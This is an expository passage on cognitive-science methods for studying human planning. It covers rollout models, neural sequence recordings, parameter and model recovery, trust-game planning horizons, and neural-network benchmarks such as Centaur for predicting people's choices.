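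The preprint *Rational decisions in multi-step environments with few rollouts* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a player with limited resources does better with many short rollouts than with a few long ones. A rollout is a single imagined sequence of steps. An earlier conference paper, *Some and Done* (Chen, Jensen and Mattar, 2024), presents a model with the same result, in which the player chooses only the first move and chance determines every later step.

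Letting the player choose later moves can be enough to reverse the answer. Suppose a player can look at six places in a tree with six options at the first move and two more after each. Each place is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability. The player can look at all six first places, or at two of them and the four places that follow them. The table shows the average reward from each strategy.

| Who makes the second move | Six first places | Two first places and the four beyond |
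|---|---|---|
| The player | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Chance | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Looking deeper is more useful when the player makes the second move than when chance does, because the player can use the information to choose the better option. If chance makes the move, the player can only average the two possibilities.

The size of the budget also matters. Chen and colleagues found that short rollouts were best when the player could examine few places, and long ones when the player could examine many. The two theories therefore disagree mainly about small budgets. In both, routes that share places tend to have similar totals. A player needs only a few rollouts when totals are related in this way, but needed many more when Chen and colleagues gave each route an unrelated total.

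Neither model fits every task in this field. In the click task, the player controls every move but can use each result to decide where to look next. In chess, the player controls every other move.

The preprint also reports two experiments where people earned rewards faster with few rollouts and adjusted how far ahead they simulated to suit the resources they had. People may stop simulating because of what they foresee, rather than after a fixed number of steps. The model in *Rollout Models of Human Planning with Exact Action Probabilities* ends an imagined sequence when the player sees enough progress towards the goal or enough movement away from it. It accounted well for many features of people's behaviour in a planning task.

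Rollouts could also explain some apparent pruning. Suppose a route loses 10 points and then gains 15 after two more moves. If the player thinks that each of these moves has a 20% chance of going wrong, the gain is worth only 0.8² × 15 = 9.6 points, so the route seems to lose 0.4 points overall and the player avoids it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this works much like an ordinary discount factor. It therefore does not explain why people in the pruning experiments seemed to discount more after a large loss than after other outcomes.

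### Brain recordings of simulated steps

Recordings of brain activity could show imagined steps directly. The earliest evidence comes from rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, are each active when a rat is in a particular place. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies in which a rat paused at a junction in a maze and these cells became active in sequences that represented the paths ahead. The sequences corresponded closely to where the rat went next.

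Studies in people using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, have found rapid sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step. The slower process is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. In five seconds, a person could simulate about six steps at the slow speed, or between 25 and 125 at the fast speed. Estimates of how much people can search therefore depend heavily on which process they use to plan, and researchers do not yet know whether the two have different roles.

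Studies have linked both the simulation of outcomes and the rapid sequences to people's decisions. These links are stronger evidence of planning than the sequences alone, because the brain could also replay past events to remember them. But the links do not show that a simulated step changed the choice.

Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people also plan when they are not choosing, such as when they receive a reward or rest between problems. A player who moves quickly may therefore be using a plan made earlier, which researchers would not detect from clicks, gaze or decision times at the moment of choice.

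## What model fitting can and cannot distinguish

Fitting a model to people's choices produces an estimate of their planning horizon even when the choices contain almost no information about it. Researchers can check how far to trust an estimate by simulating players with known horizons.

### Recovering known parameters

This check is called parameter recovery. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, which studies a test of automatic associations, describes the usual procedure. Researchers fit the model to real people's responses, use the fitted parameters to simulate new responses, and then fit the model to those. If the new estimates closely match the originals, the data can identify the parameters.

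Recovery can fail even in the earlier left/right game, where left earns 4 points and then 1, and right earns 1 point and then 8. A player with a discount factor of γ values left at 4 + γ and right at 1 + 8γ, so right is worth 7γ − 3 more. An ideal planner, with γ = 1, goes right 73% of the time at a softmax temperature of 4. A player with γ = 0.6 also goes right 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.2. A researcher who simulated one of these players and fitted the model to its choices could get back almost any discount factor above 0.43, however many rounds there were.

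We can solve this problem by adding the version in which right earns the 8 points immediately and 1 point afterwards, because right is then ahead by 4 whatever the discount factor is. The ideal planner still goes right 73% of the time, but the other player now does so 97% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate each player's temperature from the new game, then use it to estimate the discount factor from the original game. Whether they can recover the parameters depends on the problems people face as well as on the model, which is one reason Wilson and Collins advise researchers to simulate an experiment while they are still designing it.

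Parameter recovery uses simulated players that follow the model exactly. It can therefore show that an estimate would be accurate if the model were right, but not whether the model is right.

### Recovering the right model

Model recovery tests whether a model comparison can identify the correct model. Researchers simulate players from each model, fit all the models to every simulated player, and count how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* describes this check as essential before trusting a model comparison, because the result depends on the experiment's design, the number of participants and the amount of noise.

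Suppose a researcher simulates 100 players with a short horizon and 100 who plan fully but misperceive numbers, with these results.

| Simulated players | Short-horizon model fits best | Misperception model fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 90 | 10 |
| Misperception | 40 | 60 |

The short-horizon model fits best for 90% of the 100 players who have a short horizon and for 40% of the 100 who don't. So of the 130 players it fits best, only 90, or 69%, have a short horizon. *The value of confidence* reports both kinds of percentage for its own models. The 69% applies only if the two types of player are equally common. If only 20 in every 100 real participants had a short horizon, the model would fit best for 18 of them and for 32 of the others, and the 69% would fall to 36%.

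The comparison also has to be fair. Wilson and Collins warn against including rival models that have no real chance of fitting, and recommend putting equal effort into every model. The bandit study by Hudja and Woods, for example, included a softmax version of the myopic strategy but not of the optimal one.

### Errors that end up in the wrong parameter

Like the softmax temperature, the discount factor can absorb the effect of something a model leaves out, such as a dislike of uncertainty. Suppose the 8 points in the original game arrive only 60% of the time, so they are worth 4.8 points on average. Going right is then worth 5.8 points on average, and going left is worth 5. A player who dislikes uncertainty might consider the gamble only as good as a certain 3.5 points. That player would value going right at 4.5 and go left, despite looking all the way to the end.

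A researcher who assumes that people care only about average points cannot represent this dislike of uncertainty. In the researcher's model, right is ahead of left by 3.8γ − 3, where γ is the discount factor. For the player, right is behind by 0.5, which the model reproduces with a discount factor of 0.66. The player seems to have a short horizon because the model has the wrong value function. Offering the gamble on the first move and 1 point afterwards would reveal the mistake, because someone with a discount factor of 0.66 would now go right, while someone who dislikes uncertainty would still go left.

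Similarly, random choices can look like misperception. A player who presses a random key in 40% of games, and otherwise chooses perfectly, goes left 20% of the time. So does a player whose only error is misreading the 8 as a 3 in 20% of games. Adding a third key that earns nothing would distinguish the two players. The random player would press it in about 13% of games, while the player who misreads the 8 would never have a reason to.

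### Designs that separate the explanations

These extra games, like the maze with two equally large rooms, separate explanations that predict different choices. But a plausible model that the researchers didn't consider might also produce the preference.

Researchers can also change the conditions of a task in a way that should affect only one parameter. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe time pressure and counting backwards while playing chess as changes of this kind, although both may impair recognition as well as search. Making two separate changes to the same task would be more convincing. In a maze, writing the number of tiles on each room should reduce errors in number perception without changing the fitted horizon, while making people wait to see distant rooms should shorten the horizon without changing number perception.

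Sometimes one change affects the estimates of both search depth and how often players overlook patterns. Four-in-a-row players with more time, for example, seemed both to search deeper and to overlook more patterns. Parameter recovery could show whether errors in the two estimates tend to occur together.

A second measure, such as response time or gaze, is most useful when researchers leave it out of the fitting and then try to predict it with the fitted model. To do this, they have to assume how thinking produces the measure, for example that each step of search takes the same time. They also have to assume when the search stops, and in four-in-a-row, changing that assumption lowered the estimated planning depth.

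### Planning horizons in a trust game

Separating planning from other motives is especially difficult when two people play together. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, tried to do this with a ten-round game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any amount to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A generous trustee may care about fairness or be planning ahead, since generosity now encourages larger investments later.

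The model represents concern for the partner with a guilt parameter, α. The value of a round to a player is

own payoff − α × (own payoff − partner's payoff),

where the second term applies only if the player gets more than the partner. Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, so the trustee receives 60. Keeping everything is worth 60 to a trustee with no guilt and nothing to one with α = 1, while returning half is worth 30 to both. In the last round, a trustee has no future investments to encourage, so someone who is only looking ahead should keep everything. Many trustees still return half, which a long planning horizon cannot explain.

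Players in the model also have a planning horizon of zero, two or seven rounds, and differ in how far they reason about what their partner thinks of them. In simulated games, trustees who planned seven rounds ahead built up trust and exploited it late, while those who planned two rounds ahead exploited their partners too early to gain much.

Hula and colleagues tested parameter recovery with simulated pairs. They recovered guilt reliably, but investors who planned seven rounds ahead often appeared to plan only two when their trustee planned two. Looking further ahead brings no advantage with such an impulsive partner, so both kinds of investor make similar choices. Real investors might also stop planning far ahead once they notice that their partner is impulsive. The estimated horizon therefore depends on the partner as well as the investor. The researchers also gave everyone the same softmax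 temperature, so differences in how randomly people chose could have affected the other estimates.

They then fitted the model to 195 real pairs. Compared with investors paired with anonymous healthy trustees, investors had shorter estimated horizons when the trustee had borderline personality disorder, which often makes relationships unstable, or came from a group with lower socio-economic status.

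Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, found that the original model had missed two influences on people's choices. One was risk aversion, which they represented by multiplying the money an investor keeps by a factor that varies from person to person. With a factor of 1.6, keeping 20 units feels like 32, so the investor would rather keep them than send them and get 30 back. The other was irritation, which makes a disappointed player temporarily stop planning and caring about fairness. With both additions, the model typically gave an investor's actual choice a probability of about 43%, up from about 27%, compared with 20% for guessing.

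In the new model, the investors' planning horizons no longer differed significantly between groups. Risk aversion or irritation may have looked like a short horizon in the original analysis. But the later study included only 93 of the pairs and compared trustees with borderline personality disorder to healthy trustees of similar socio-economic status. It also allowed horizons of only one to four rounds. Any of these changes could have removed the difference.

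Researchers have since used the trust game to measure planning in other studies. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018), Luo, Hétu and colleagues tested 78 adults from a trial that had randomly assigned some of them to intensive education before the age of five. The estimated horizon averaged 2.45 rounds in the education group and 2.08 in the trial's control group, but the difference was not significant. The education group's horizon was significantly longer than the 2.01 rounds of 252 adults from outside the trial, but those adults differed from the education group in many other ways. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they invested or earned. Wilson and Collins say that modelling is rarely informative when simple analyses of behaviour show no effect, so the study is weak evidence that early education lengthens people's planning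 horizon.

### Neural networks as a yardstick

Even the best model in a comparison may miss much of what is predictable about people's choices. To estimate how much it misses, researchers can train a neural network to predict the same choices without building in any assumptions about how people think. In a four-in-a-row study that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, researchers used almost 11 million games from the mobile app and trained 25 networks of increasing size, until larger ones no longer predicted moves noticeably better.

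The best network correctly predicted 41.7% of moves in games not used to train it, compared with 34.9% for the planning model. It typically gave people's actual moves a probability about 35% higher than the planning model did. But the network also failed to predict many of the moves that the planning model predicted worst, such as those that passed up an immediate win. These mistakes apparently depend little on the position, as we would expect from random lapses of attention.

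Researchers used the network to find that people favor the corners in the opening, especially the top left, although this has no strategic benefit. In other positions where the network and the planning model disagreed strongly, the planning model often failed to block an immediate loss, a mistake people did not systematically make. The model assigned such high values to attacking moves elsewhere that it pruned the blocking move before searching. Searching deeper would not have helped, because the blocking move was no longer in the tree.

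Giving extra weight to immediate threats corrected this error. Also giving value to lines of three with no room for a fourth piece did not improve the model further. The best version closed only about a tenth of the gap to the network, so most of what the planning model misses remains unexplained. Leaving out the extra weight on threats may also have distorted earlier estimates of pruning or feature omission, because the fitting method could have adjusted those parameters to make the model block more often.

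A particular person's moves might be more predictable than the network's accuracy suggests, because the network was given only the board, not who was playing or how long they had thought. The researchers sorted the disagreements by hand, so they may have noticed mainly the patterns that made sense to them.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied a similar idea to many tasks at once. They built a model, Centaur, by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It typically gave people's choices a probability about 14% higher than those models did. When Centaur played the two-step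 task, some of its games looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and some like a mixture, as people's do.

This advantage suggests that the specialised models leave out something predictable, but Centaur has no parameter for planning depth or perceptual error that would show what it is. Some of the specialised models also predicted poorly. In a three-option bandit task that was not in Centaur's training data, the specialised model had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.98 (lower is better), compared with 1.10 for guessing and 0.42 for Centaur. Centaur reads each experiment as text, so it is poorly suited to studying mistakes that depend on how a board or maze looks.

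People tended to take longer when Centaur's predictions of their choices were less certain, and this uncertainty accounted for response times better than the specialised models' uncertainty did. A slow response may therefore mean only that the choice was hard to predict, not that the person searched more deeply.

Recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one choice to the next, can be useful with smaller data sets and simpler tasks. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers have so far used these networks mainly to discover models of learning from rewards, so the networks have contributed less to the study of planning.

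### Inferring goals from failed plans

All of these methods assume that researchers know what a person is trying to achieve. Researchers who don't know this may mistake a planning error for evidence of a different goal. Suppose a maze contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A player uses their first key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, without collecting the other keys they need, and gets stuck.

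An observer who expects nearly optimal play would think this move very unlikely from a player who wanted the blue gem, because it makes the gem impossible to reach. Suppose the observer gives the move a probability of 1% if the player wants the blue gem and 5% if they want either of the others, since the detour sets them back less in those cases. If all three goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the player wants the blue gem falls to 0.01/0.11, or 9%. But an observer who knows that people often plan only part of the route might raise the 1% to 60%. With the other two still at 5%, the probability that the player wants the blue gem rises to 0.60/0.70, or 86%.

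In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an observer model of this second kind. It assumes that a player examines a limited, randomly varying number of situations, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out. The model simulates such players with different goals and gives more weight to those whose actions match the observed ones.

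The researchers compared the limited-planning observer's judgements with those of eight people who watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Its correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an observer that assumed optimal play with random errors. In one route, the player picked up a key and later turned back for another key needed to reach the blue gem. People and the limited-planning observer then favoured the blue gem. The other observer continued to favour the yellow gem because it treated turning back as a random error.

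Eight people are a small sample, and their judgements show how people interpret others' actions, which may differ from how players plan. In a separate test on routes by five human players, the limited-planning observer ranked the correct gem first 79% of the time after seeing three quarters of the route. This did not require working out why a plan had failed. A player who overlooked a locked door could get stuck in the same place as one who had not planned that far, and the observer might correctly identify the goal in both cases.
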